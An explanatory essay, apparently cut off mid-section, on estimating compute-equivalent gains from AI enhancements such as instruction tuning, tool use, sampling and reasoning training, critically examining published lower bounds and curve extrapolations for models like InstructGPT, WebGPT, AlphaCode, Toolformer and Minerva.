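# Estimating compute-equivalent gains when an enhanced model outscores every pretrained model

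## What a compute-equivalent gain is and what it needs

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) expresses how much a technique improves an AI model as a multiple of training compute. If a technique has a CEG of 5 on some test, the model would need five times as much training compute to reach the same score without it.

Language models get most of their ability in pretraining, a long and expensive run in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that this run takes. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 5,300 A100s one week.

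Developers can also improve a model a great deal after pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques for doing this, called enhancements. They include giving the model a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, wrapping it in a program that divides up a task, choosing among many sampled answers, and further training on a small set of better data. Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model write out long chains of thought before it answers, is also an enhancement, but it came into use after the survey. The one-off compute for an enhancement is typically under 1% of pretraining compute, though some enhancements multiply the compute needed to run the model by a hundred.

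Researchers judge an enhancement by its effect on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions usually scored by the percentage answered correctly. Gains in percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks, because researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether ten more points on mathematics problems is a larger advance than ten more on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Training compute can serve as a common unit because more of it tends to raise scores on most benchmarks.

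Forecasters have a further reason to want this unit, because they already project how much compute developers will use. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, they usually then multiply that compute by the efficiency gain from better methods and call the product "effective compute". *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement about research experiments, reports its scores in effective compute so that they can be used directly in forecasts. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a CEG of 10 would be worth about twenty months of growth.

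Policy analysts care about CEGs because some laws use thresholds for training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a CEG of 10 would therefore perform, on the tasks in question, like a model at twice the threshold, even though its own training compute is far below it. A recital of the Act suggests adding the compute that developers spend on enhancements, but fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute, so this barely changes the total. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds also don't cover inference, the computation a model uses while answering.

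### The definition and the formula

Davidson and colleagues define the CEG in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, using that compute as efficiently as possible, and measure its score p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p∗ that a model with the same training compute reaches with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need in order to score p∗, again with efficient training.
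4. Divide C′ by C.

Nearly all the difficulty sits in step 3, since as a rule nobody has trained the model it describes. The usual way round this is to collect a baseline family, meaning several models without the enhancement that differ in training compute, and to fit a baseline curve f that gives the score for each amount of compute. Reading the curve backwards, from score to compute, gives C′, and the definition becomes

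CEG = f⁻¹(p∗) / C

where C is the training compute of the model underneath the enhancement. The unenhanced score p has dropped out. If that model happens to lie above the curve, because its developers had better data than the rest of the family for instance, the formula credits the surplus to the enhancement.

The idea goes back to Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), who wanted to measure the skill of agents that learn to play video games in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. Raw scores were a poor measure. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some ability at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, and not much more to average 15 or 20. They instead used intrinsic performance, which is the least compute that would bring some model in the family, whatever its size, up to a given score. Davidson and colleagues describe the CEG as a ratio of two such quantities.

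Hilton and colleagues assume only that a higher score takes more compute, and they infer the shape of the relation from the data. They note that their method can therefore extrapolate to model sizes nobody has trained, but not to scores nobody has reached, unless the score is a "natural performance metric", one that varies smoothly and simply with compute. They found such metrics for two of their games, but in one of them the smooth relation began to fail among the strongest players. Anyone who extends a baseline curve on a language benchmark implicitly assumes that percentage correct, perhaps after some transformation, is a natural metric too.

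A CEG also applies only to one benchmark and one scale. Davidson and colleagues found that access to a calculator, a search engine and a translator gave a model a gain of more than twentyfold on factual questions but no significant gain on translation. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. One could equally define the gain as the compute an enhancement saves at a given score, but that definition gives a different number when the gain changes with scale.

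### Straight lines and S-curves

Training compute varies so widely that researchers plot it on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. The simplest baseline curve is a straight line on that axis, a log-linear fit: the score rises by a fixed number of points, s, for each tenfold increase in compute. For a model that starts on the line, an enhancement worth Δ points then has

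CEG = 10^(Δ/s)

The score difference is in the exponent, so adding points multiplies the compute-equivalent gain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Epoch AI finds that scores rise about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that slope, a gain of 12 points corresponds to a factor of 10, 24 points to a factor of 100, and 36 points to a factor of 1,000. A three-point measurement error changes the estimate by a factor of 1.8.

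The slope is also in the exponent, so the estimate is sensitive to it. Davidson and colleagues estimated a CEG of about 400 for LATS, a program that has a model search through a tree of possible actions, on a question-answering benchmark. The program scored 39 points above an earlier method. GPT-4 had scored 15 points above GPT-3.5 with roughly ten times the training compute, by their estimate, and 10^(39/15) is about 400. They call the figure very uncertain because only two models determine the line. If those two had differed by 13 points instead of 15, the estimate would have been 1,000. The calculation is much less sensitive to the slope when the enhancement's gain is smaller. For a better way of training a model to check mathematical solutions, they had an 8-point gain against a 20-point rise over a 200-fold increase in compute, which gives 200^(8/20), or about 8.

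A straight line cannot fit scores at every level of compute, because a percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) shows scores on two common benchmarks curving upward at low compute and flattening at high compute. On multiple-choice tests, the lower end is the score from random guessing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats the relation as roughly sigmoidal. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, steep in the middle, and then levels off towards a ceiling it never passes. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* uses a sigmoid fit to estimate CEGs. It finds the compute at which the curve reaches the enhanced model's score, then divides that by the compute of the model without reasoning training.

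### What the formula needs

The developers of the baseline family must have trained it close to optimally, balancing model size and training text to get the most out of a given amount of compute. If the largest model was trained on too little text for its size, its score is too low, the curve is too flat, and the CEG comes out too high. A badly trained small model has the opposite effect. Davidson and colleagues think undertraining inflated their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons step by step. Using Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was undertrained, they estimated a CEG of about 9 on some mathematics benchmarks. With another set of models, which they expected to be better trained, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. Part of that drop comes from the tasks, which were less mathematical, so the comparison does not isolate the effect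 of poor training.

The curve must also rise with compute. On the eighth benchmark, Aqua, the model with 175 billion parameters scored below the one with 52 billion, so the fitted line sloped downwards and the higher enhanced score corresponded to a smaller model. Step-by-step reasoning raised the larger model's score by more than ten points, but the formula returned a CEG of 0.05, equivalent to discarding 95% of the compute. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate meaningless. A flat curve is probably more misleading, because the result looks impressive. When extra compute barely raises the score, even a slight improvement translates into an enormous CEG. Below 10²⁴ FLOP most models do little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, so a family of models from that range would produce a flat curve.

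Finally, the curve has to reach the enhanced model's score at some amount of compute. The kind of estimate we get depends on whether it does and whether any real model is near that point.

### An invented family of three models

Suppose three models without any enhancement, trained with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, score 20%, 40% and 60%. The procedure that Davidson and colleagues set out asks for at least three scales before fitting a curve, although their LATS estimate and their second set of chain-of-thought estimates rest on two. A straight line with a slope of 20 points per tenfold increase passes exactly through all of them. So does this sigmoid, which has a floor of zero and a ceiling of 80:

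score = 80 / (1 + 3^(24 − log₁₀ C))

Dividing each score by its distance from the ceiling gives 20/60, 40/40 and 60/20, a ratio that triples with each tenfold increase in compute, as the sigmoid requires. The three scores fit the sigmoid and the line equally well, but the next model up, at 10²⁶ FLOP, would score 72 on the sigmoid and 80 on the line. Real data can also fit both shapes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted them to scores against the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and both matched the observed range well.

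Now apply an enhancement to the middle model, so that C is 10²⁴, and consider four scores it might reach.

| Enhanced score | CEG from the straight line | CEG from the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 72 | 40 | 100 |
| 79 | 89 | 9,500 |
| 85 | 180 | no solution |

A score of 50 lies within the fitted range, between the models that scored 40 and 60. The two curves nearly agree there because real models constrain them on both sides, so the result, about 3, can fairly be called a measurement. *TasteVal* has a problem at the lower end of such a range, where a system weaker than everything on its reference curve gets much the same reading however weak it is. The remedy there is to link several reference curves through systems that can be measured on two of them.

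At a score of 72, the enhanced model beats every model in the family, including one with ten times its training compute, so its CEG exceeds 10 as long as scores rise with compute. Any more exact figure depends on the shape of the curve at compute levels where there are no models. The line gives a CEG of 40 and the sigmoid gives 100. At 79, one point under the ceiling, their estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, and the sigmoid implies a training run of nearly 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI warns that for very large CEGs the implied run may be a "purely fictional hypothetical", since not enough text exists to pretrain a model many orders of magnitude larger than today's. These estimates depend on the choice of curve, and a reader who sees only the final number can't tell how much that choice contributed.

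A score of 85 lies above the sigmoid's ceiling of 80, so no amount of compute reaches it on that curve. This means f⁻¹(85) does not exist, and neither does the CEG. The straight line still gives a CEG of 180, but only because it has no ceiling; it passes 100% just beyond 10²⁷ FLOP. The missing solution is not a secure finding about the enhancement either, because the sigmoid's ceiling is inferred from three scores. If the largest model had scored 62 instead of 60, the same fitting procedure would have put the ceiling at 89 and the CEG at about 1,500.

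## Reading a lower bound off the largest pretrained model

The enhanced model that scored 72 in the invented family had a CEG above 10, whichever curve one fitted. This lower bound is the training compute of a plain model (one without the enhancement) divided by that of the smaller enhanced model that beat it. Davidson and colleagues obtained many of their figures this way because they ran no experiments of their own and had few data points for fitting curves.

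### The procedure

They set out the steps in an appendix. For each benchmark in a paper, they look for two models that meet five conditions:

1. The larger model does not have the enhancement.
2. The smaller model has it.
3. The larger model took more compute to train.
4. The smaller model nevertheless scores higher.
5. The two models share an architecture and a training method, apart from their size, the amount of training data and the enhancement itself.

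If a pair of models meets all five conditions, the CEG is greater than the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's. Davidson and colleagues sometimes relax the last two conditions. When the enhanced model scores only slightly below the larger one, they treat the ratio as a rough point estimate instead of a bound. When it scores well below, they fit a curve if they have the data for one. When no two models share an architecture, they use the closest match.

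When several pairs qualify on one benchmark, the rule is to keep the highest ratio. This makes sense if every pair gives a true lower bound, because a CEG above 100 is also above 10. They reject a pair if, for example, a stronger plain baseline exists, or the enhanced model combines several techniques and they want the effect of only one. They also leave out benchmarks scored by a language model and those that measure fairness, alignment or safety more than capability.

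The compute figures mostly come from the rule of thumb that pretraining takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the network) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. The compute ratio between two models is then their parameter ratio times their token ratio, or just their parameter ratio if both were trained on the same amount of text.

### Four bounds

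InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers. They then trained a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gave to the fine-tuned model's answers. They did this with models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. According to Davidson and colleagues, the smallest InstructGPT beats the largest plain GPT-3 on three public benchmarks: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and two summarisation tests, CNN/DM and TLDR.

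Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser and trained it to search, follow links and quote passages by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. Their smallest version, with 760 million parameters, wrote four answers to each question, and a reward model picked the best. On TruthfulQA, this version outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, both in the share of answers that were true and in the share that were true and informative. The resulting lower bound applies to the browser and the choice among four answers together.

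*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes AlphaCode, a system that solves programming contest problems. It generates many candidate programs for each problem, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits at most ten of the rest. The enhancement is generating a thousand times more candidates. The smallest AlphaCode model outperforms one with about 30 times as many parameters when the small model generates a million candidates per problem and the larger one generates a thousand.

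Toolformer is the tool-using model behind the twentyfold gain on factual questions mentioned earlier. It is a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters. *Toolformer* (2023) reports that the model scores 53.5 on T-REx, a test of factual recall, while GPT-3 scores 39.8. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scores 40.4 and GPT-3 scores 14.0.

| Smaller, enhanced model | Larger, plain model | Compute ratio | Published bound |
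|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion | 175 / 1.3 = 135 | more than 130 |
| WebGPT, 760 million | GPT-3, 175 billion | 175 / 0.76 = 230 | more than 220 |
| AlphaCode, 284 million, a million samples | AlphaCode, 8.7 billion, a thousand samples | 108 | more than 100 |
| Toolformer, 1.5 × 10²² FLOP | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 21 | more than 20 |

OpenAI trained all the GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, so the tokens cancel in the first two rows. They don't cancel for AlphaCode, where the smaller model read 354 billion tokens and the larger one 1,250 billion. The full division is

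(8.7 × 10⁹ × 1,250 × 10⁹) / (284 × 10⁶ × 354 × 10⁹) ≈ 108

Davidson and colleagues print 102 for the same division, which makes no difference to a bound of 100.

### What sets the size of the bound

Benchmark scores are used only to determine whether a pair of models qualifies. The bound is then the ratio of the two models' compute, which the developers chose before testing. It can't exceed the compute of the largest plain model divided by that of the smallest enhanced one, however good the enhancement is. The bound therefore mainly reflects the spread of model sizes in the experiment and is a poor measure of how strong the enhancement is.

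WebGPT shows this most clearly, because Nakano and colleagues tested it at three sizes and every version beat every plain GPT-3 model on TruthfulQA. The bound is 230 for the 760-million-parameter version, 13 for the 13-billion-parameter version, and 1 for the 175-billion-parameter version. It fell with size even though the larger versions gave true and informative answers more often and had more answers to choose from, 16 and 64 instead of four.

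The lower bound also stays the same when only the strength of the enhancement changes. *Toolformer* includes a run with the tools switched off, which leaves only the effect of the extra fine-tuning. That model scores 14.8 on ASDiv, just above GPT-3's 14.0, which gives a compute-equivalent gain of more than 20. With the tools on, the model scores 40.4, but the estimate is still "more than 20".

InstructGPT reports that instruction training improves its 1.3-billion-parameter model from 59% to 81% on SST, where a model labels snippets of text as positive or negative. The trained model outscores the plain 6-billion-parameter model but not the largest, which scores 90%, so the bound is 6/1.3, or 4.6. On CNN/DM, its score for overlap with reference summaries rises from 0.182 to 0.214, and the bound is 135. I would not conclude from these two bounds that instruction training helps summarisation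 thirty times more than sentiment labelling.

The two results differ because GPT-3's own score rises steeply with size on SST and hardly at all on CNN/DM.

Sometimes the design of the experiment caps the bound. AlphaCode's developers also tested six techniques for improving and selecting programs, and Davidson and colleagues give these a bound of 6. The published comparison removes the techniques only from the 1.1-billion-parameter model. That model took 6.5 times as much compute as the smallest one, so the bound could not have exceeded 6.5.

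The method is least informative when a developer enhances its largest model, which is the case forecasters most want to know about. No larger unenhanced model exists for it to outscore, so the lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain is "more than 1", which means only that the enhancement helped. To get a more useful number, researchers have to extend the baseline curve beyond the models they have.

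### How InstructGPT reached 3,900

The survey's highest bound, more than 3,900, is also for InstructGPT. It comes from a different measure, how often human judges preferred a model's answers to those of a fixed reference model. Davidson and colleagues read from the published graph that fine-tuning on demonstrations improved a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in size would have, and that reinforcement learning then improved the fine-tuned model by more than a 130-fold increase would have. Multiplying 30 by 130 gives 3,900. A footnote to the same passage has 4 × 130 = 520 instead, without explaining the 4.

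The two gains come from different model sizes. The gain of 130 means that the 1.3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning beat the 175-billion-parameter model with fine-tuning alone. The gain of 30 matches the step from 6 to 175 billion parameters, so it appears to mean that the fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model beat the largest prompted GPT-3. To combine the gains, we need to know how large a plain model would have to be to match the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. If fine-tuning is worth a factor of 30 at that size too, the answer is about 5 trillion parameters. But the experiment had no plain model above 175 billion parameters, so it shows only that fine-tuning helped at that size. This gives a lower bound of 1 for the gain from fine-tuning and 130 for the combined gain.

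So 3,900 is an extrapolation, even though it is presented as a lower bound. It assumes that a gain measured at 6 billion parameters holds at 175 billion. Elsewhere in the survey, Davidson and colleagues say they avoid extrapolating gains to larger models and expect combined enhancements to yield much less than the product of their separate CEGs. The true figure could still be above 3,900, since both factors are lower bounds, but the data don't establish that it is.

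The preference score has a separate problem. Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic because the reinforcement learning was designed to improve it. Ouyang and colleagues did check a narrower concern, that the models had merely learned the tastes of particular judges. New judges who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. The preference therefore seems real, but the score still compares models trained to please a reader with models trained to continue web text, and more pretraining is an inefficient way to teach a model to please a reader.

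### What can break a bound

The lower bound is less reliable if the pretrained model it uses was badly trained, because outscoring that model proves less than the compute ratio suggests. A simple check is to look for a pretrained model that scores as high with less training compute. If there is one, some of the larger model's compute was wasted, and the bound should use the model trained with less compute.

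For example, AlphaCode's largest version, with 41 billion parameters, stopped training early for lack of resources, and *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* describes it as relatively undertrained. With a thousand samples, it and the 8.7-billion-parameter version both solve 16.9% of the validation problems, so a small model that beats one should also beat the other, rounding aside. Keeping the pair that gives the highest bound would raise it from 108 to about 395, with no new evidence that extra sampling helps. Davidson and colleagues used the smaller figure, and the equal scores support that choice.

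InstructGPT's bounds are less reliable. On CNN/DM, the plain 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 scores 0.197 and the 175-billion-parameter one scores 0.196. Using the smaller model reduces the bound from 135 to 4.6. Ouyang and colleagues' table also lists the same twelve numbers for CNN/DM and TLDR, although CNN/DM uses news articles and TLDR uses Reddit posts. One row is probably a copy of the other, in which case we know the scores for only two of the three benchmarks with a bound of 130.

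On TruthfulQA, extra pretraining compute brought no visible gain. With the standard question-and-answer prompt, the plain 1.3-billion-parameter model gives true answers 31.2% of the time and the plain 175-billion-parameter model 28.4%. The procedure would therefore give the small model a bound of more than 130 with no enhancement. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scores 29.7%, above the large model but below the small model it started from. With 817 questions, differences this small could be chance. Nakano and colleagues likewise found that GPT-3's share of true and informative answers did not rise with size, so WebGPT's bound of 220 on that measure is due in large part to the weak baseline.

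Even where scores rise with size, the largest GPT-3 was probably undertrained. Davidson and colleagues use a rule under which the best number of training tokens is about twice the square root of the training compute. For GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, that comes to 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly four times the 300 billion it was trained on. A model with a better balance between size and training tokens could have reached the same scores with less compute. This lowers the true bound for InstructGPT, WebGPT and Toolformer, though we can't calculate by how much from the rule alone.

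Comparing models from different families adds another source of error, because they differ in more than compute. Toolformer's base model, GPT-J, already beats the 66-billion-parameter OPT on two of the three factual tests, by 4.9 to 2.9 and 31.9 to 30.1, although OPT was trained with about seven times as much compute. Using those tests to claim a bound of 7 against OPT would mean attributing to the tools an advantage that GPT-J had without them. The comparison with GPT-3 is more reliable, because GPT-3 outscores plain GPT-J and Toolformer's 26-point lead on ASDiv is probably too wide to be explained by a difference in training data.

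Keeping the highest pair makes all of these errors worse, because a pair with an unusually weak large model tends to produce the highest ratio. The choice of test also matters. Ouyang and colleagues report TruthfulQA scores for three prompts and two measures. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beats the largest GPT-3 in three of the six combinations, ties in one and loses in two. A variant trained without pretraining text mixed in wins all six, so the result also depends on which version counts as InstructGPT. TruthfulQA arguably should be left out altogether, because Ouyang and colleagues list it among their safety tests, which the procedure excludes.

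Researchers who invent a method usually choose its benchmarks too. Davidson and colleagues point out that these researchers may favour tests on which their method does well, and are more likely to include a larger model without the enhancement when the comparison makes the method look good. Both biases carry over into a survey of published papers.

Orca is a 13-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned on detailed answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a practice known as distillation. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests, so Davidson and colleagues used the ratio of ChatGPT's training compute to Orca's as a point estimate of the CEG. ChatGPT's training compute is not public, so they assumed it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and took the geometric midpoint, which gives a CEG of about 10.

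The CEG for a distilled model also excludes the compute used to train its teacher. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Orca's teacher, GPT-4, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than 200 times as much as Orca. The CEG therefore measures how much compute a developer saves by copying an ability that already exists, which helps in judging who could obtain a given capability. It has little bearing on how far the best models can advance because, as Davidson and colleagues note, the largest models have no better teacher to learn from.

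Davidson and colleagues concede most of these points, but reply that many uncertain estimates can still be informative together, and that researchers can identify and exclude the most misleading ones. They put the typical gain at 5 to 30 times on relevant benchmarks. Averaging removes random errors, but not errors that mostly inflate the estimates, such as those from undertrained large models and tests that favour the enhancement. Strict lower bounds underestimate the gain, and nobody knows whether the two biases cancel.

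There is also reason to doubt the typical figure, because an average of these lower bounds partly reflects the model sizes that developers happened to train. In the survey, few-shot prompting, which shows a model some solved examples, and a verifier that picks the best of 100 mathematical solutions both have a bound of 26, because both were tested on GPT-3 models of about 6 and 175 billion parameters. The claim that cheap enhancements can be worth a tenfold or greater increase in compute on suitable tasks has better support. In cases like Toolformer's arithmetic, the larger model was clearly stronger and still lost by a wide margin.

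### Small reasoning models in competition mathematics

Reasoning training has let small models outscore larger ones across much wider gaps in size. The usual test is the AIME, an American school mathematics contest with 30 problems a year. In *Command A* (2025), the developer Cohere reports a score of 20.0% on the 2024 contest for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama, which has no reasoning training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 28.7%, plus or minus 4.8, for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters.

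If both models had read the same number of tokens, the compute ratio would be 405/1.5, or 270. More generally it is

270 × (tokens for the 405-billion-parameter model / tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model)

so the bound halves if the small model read twice as much text. It shrinks further under the check for a cheaper plain model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama in Cohere's table also scores 20.0% on the contest, and beats the larger one on MATH, another set of competition problems, by 77.0 to 73.9. Using that model, the bound at equal token counts is 47.

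The small model also fails the test that Orca failed. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the outputs of R1, its own much larger reasoning model. The bound therefore includes the effects of distillation as well as reasoning, and it compares two model families with different training data. Later reinforcement learning seems to have added little. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* lists five or so models that other groups trained further from the same starting point, with scores between 24.4% and 34.7%, mostly within the margin of error. All of them beat the large Llama, so they would all get the same bound, even those that scored lower than the model they started from.

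The scores of newer small models are harder to attribute to chance. *AgentMath* (2025) reports 55.5% for OpenReasoning-1.5B, which works in text alone, and 59.6% for its own 1.7-billion-parameter model, which can also run code. It reports 87.7% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, so at equal token counts the Qwen3 model's bound is 405/3 = 135 against the 405-billion-parameter Llama and 70/3 ≈ 23 against the 70-billion-parameter one. Both bounds are half those of the model that scored 28.7%, because the Qwen3 model uses twice as many parameters. Before treating any of these newer scores as evidence about reasoning training alone, one would have to establish whose solutions the models learned from.

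## Extending the fitted curve past the largest model

To get past the limit on the lower bound, researchers extrapolate the baseline curve beyond the largest model. They choose a form for the curve and fit it to the baseline family. C′ is now the compute at which the extended curve reaches the enhanced score, and they divide it by C as before.

Davidson and colleagues allow either a log-linear fit or a power law, provided the curve fits the data well. They add that benchmark scores often level off or even fall as models grow, so readers should take these estimates "with a grain of salt". With only three models, a good fit is also weak evidence for the curve, because both forms have two adjustable parameters, leaving only one extra data point to test the fit.

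It helps to write the result as a product of two factors, where C_max is the training compute of the largest baseline model:

CEG = (C_max / C) × (C′ / C_max)

The first factor is the lower bound from the previous section, and it is based on a model that somebody trained and tested. The second factor is extrapolated, so it depends on the shape of the curve in a region with no models.

### Minerva

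The survey's most extreme estimates come from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM for mathematics and science. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) further trained three pretrained PaLM models on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Their main contribution was a large dataset that kept the formulas, which standard cleaning tends to strip out. They also tried majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions to a problem and submits the most common answer.

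On the competition problems of MATH, they report these scores:

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva beats the largest PaLM even without voting. All three PaLM models were pretrained on 780 billion tokens, so the compute ratio between the largest and smallest is their parameter ratio, 540/8, and the CEG is more than 67. Davidson and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the PaLM scores, which gave the 8-billion-parameter model a CEG of 1,700 from fine-tuning and 1,200,000 from fine-tuning and voting together. They say some of their Minerva estimates "seem implausibly high" and suspect that the straight line is the wrong shape.

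Their summary table nevertheless lists fine-tuning with voting as "> 2000" on two mathematics benchmarks. No pair of models supports that bound, because the largest PaLM took only 67 times as much compute as the smallest. The figure appears to come from the lower of two extrapolated estimates, which was 2,400 on OCWCourses, a set of university science problems.

The straight-line calculation is short enough to redo by hand. The refits that follow are the author's own calculations from the published scores. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count in billions, which is 0.903, 1.792 and 2.732 for the three PaLM models. The average x is 1.809 and the average score is 4.9. Least squares gives a slope of 4.00 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the line is

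score = 4.9 + 4.00 × (x − 1.809)

Setting the score to 14.1 gives x = 1.809 + 9.2/4.00 = 4.109. The model that Minerva started from is at 0.903, so the gap is 3.206 orders of magnitude, or a CEG of about 1,600. A score of 25.4 gives x = 6.934, a gap of 6.031 and a CEG of about 1.1 million. Both CEGs are close to the published figures. Replacing the rounded sizes with the exact parameter counts (8.63, 62.50 and 540.35 billion) lowers the two CEGs to about 1,400 and 830,000, and reduces the measured factor from 67 to 63.

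The obvious alternative is a logistic curve, which is the sigmoid of the invented family with its ceiling raised to 100%. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer (the score divided by its distance from 100) turns the curve into a straight line, and the same least-squares method applies. The three PaLM scores become −4.185, −3.079 and −2.338, with an average of −3.200 and a slope of 1.007:

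ln(score / (100 − score)) = −3.200 + 1.007 × (x − 1.809)

For 14.1% the left-hand side is −1.807, which gives x = 3.193 and a CEG of about 200. For 25.4% it is −1.077, which gives x = 3.917 and a CEG of about 1,000.

The third row below uses a power law, the other form the survey's procedure allows. In a power law, the score rather than the odds grows by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute.

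| Curve fitted to PaLM (own calculation) | CEG, fine-tuning | Extrapolated part | CEG, fine-tuning and voting | Extrapolated part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1,600 | 24 | 1.1 million | 16,000 |
| Logistic | 200 | 3 | 1,000 | 15 |
| Power law | 180 | 2.6 | 720 | 11 |

Every row includes the same measured factor of 67. For fine-tuning alone, that factor makes up over half of the distance on the logarithmic axis even with the straight line, and the three curves give estimates within a factor of ten of each other. With voting, the straight line must extend more than four orders of magnitude past the largest PaLM, and its estimate is about a thousand times the logistic one.

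The curves diverge because the logistic curve steepens as scores rise above the floor, while the straight line gains four points per tenfold increase in compute at every score. At 25%, the logistic curve gains about 19 points per tenfold increase. The 11 points that voting adds therefore correspond to about 700 times as much compute on the straight line, but only 5 times as much on the logistic curve.

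### Whether the PaLM scores favour one curve

The PaLM scores rise slightly faster at larger scales, by 3.3 points per tenfold increase in compute between the two smaller models and by 4.7 between the two larger ones. A straight line cannot reproduce this change in slope, while the logistic curve above steepens too much and puts the largest PaLM at 9.4% instead of 8.8%.

For a fair comparison, both curves should minimise the same errors. Refitting the logistic curve to the percentages instead of the logarithm of the odds gives CEGs of about 260 and 1,700. The squared errors then sum to 0.27 squared percentage points for the logistic curve and 0.28 for the straight line. So two curves that fit the data about equally well imply CEGs of 1,700 and 1.1 million. The logistic fit also assumes a ceiling of 100%, which nobody can infer from scores below 9%. Lowering the ceiling to 50%, and fitting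 the logarithm of the odds as before, raises the estimates from 200 to about 220 and from 1,000 to about 1,800.

The larger Minerva models give a better reason to distrust the straight line. The following results come from applying each curve to fine-tuning alone at all three sizes.

| Model | Measured factor | CEG, straight line | CEG, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, 8 billion | 67 | 1,600 | 200 |
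| Minerva, 62 billion | 9 | 500,000 | 170 |
| Minerva, 540 billion | 1 | 1.8 million | 38 |

If the straight line were right, the same technique would have a CEG a thousand times larger for the largest model than for the smallest, even though the largest model got only 26 billion tokens of further training and the smallest got 164 billion. A CEG can change with scale, so this doesn't prove the straight line wrong. But the logistic curve gives a smaller gain when the fine-tuning is shorter, which is more plausible.

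The implied training runs support the same conclusion. The smallest PaLM took about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Multiplying that by 1.1 million gives 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 2,000 times what Davidson and colleagues estimate for GPT-4, while multiplying it by 1,000 gives about twice their estimate.

Both curves fit later models poorly, though. The 405-billion-parameter Llama scores 73.9% on MATH, which the straight line reaches at more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP and the logistic curve at about 5 × 10²⁷. Llama would have had to train on about two quadrillion tokens to use even the lower amount of compute. More likely, its developers used better data and methods than PaLM's, including, perhaps, more mathematical text. An extrapolated CEG for Minerva therefore estimates how far Google would have had to scale up PaLM's training recipe. Developers who wanted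 a model good at mathematics could have changed the recipe instead, as Lewkowycz and colleagues did.

As in the invented family, the choice of curve matters much less inside the fitted range. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the smallest Minerva with voting scores 43.4%, which is within the PaLM models' range of 22.0% to 58.7%. Davidson and colleagues report a CEG of 12, and refitting gives 12 with a straight line and 13 with a logistic curve. On MATH, with the same models and techniques, the estimates differ a thousandfold.

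### LATS and a line through two points

The estimate of about 400 for LATS, the tree-search program, is based only on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their assumed compute ratio limits the measured factor to 10, and the remaining factor of 40 is extrapolated.

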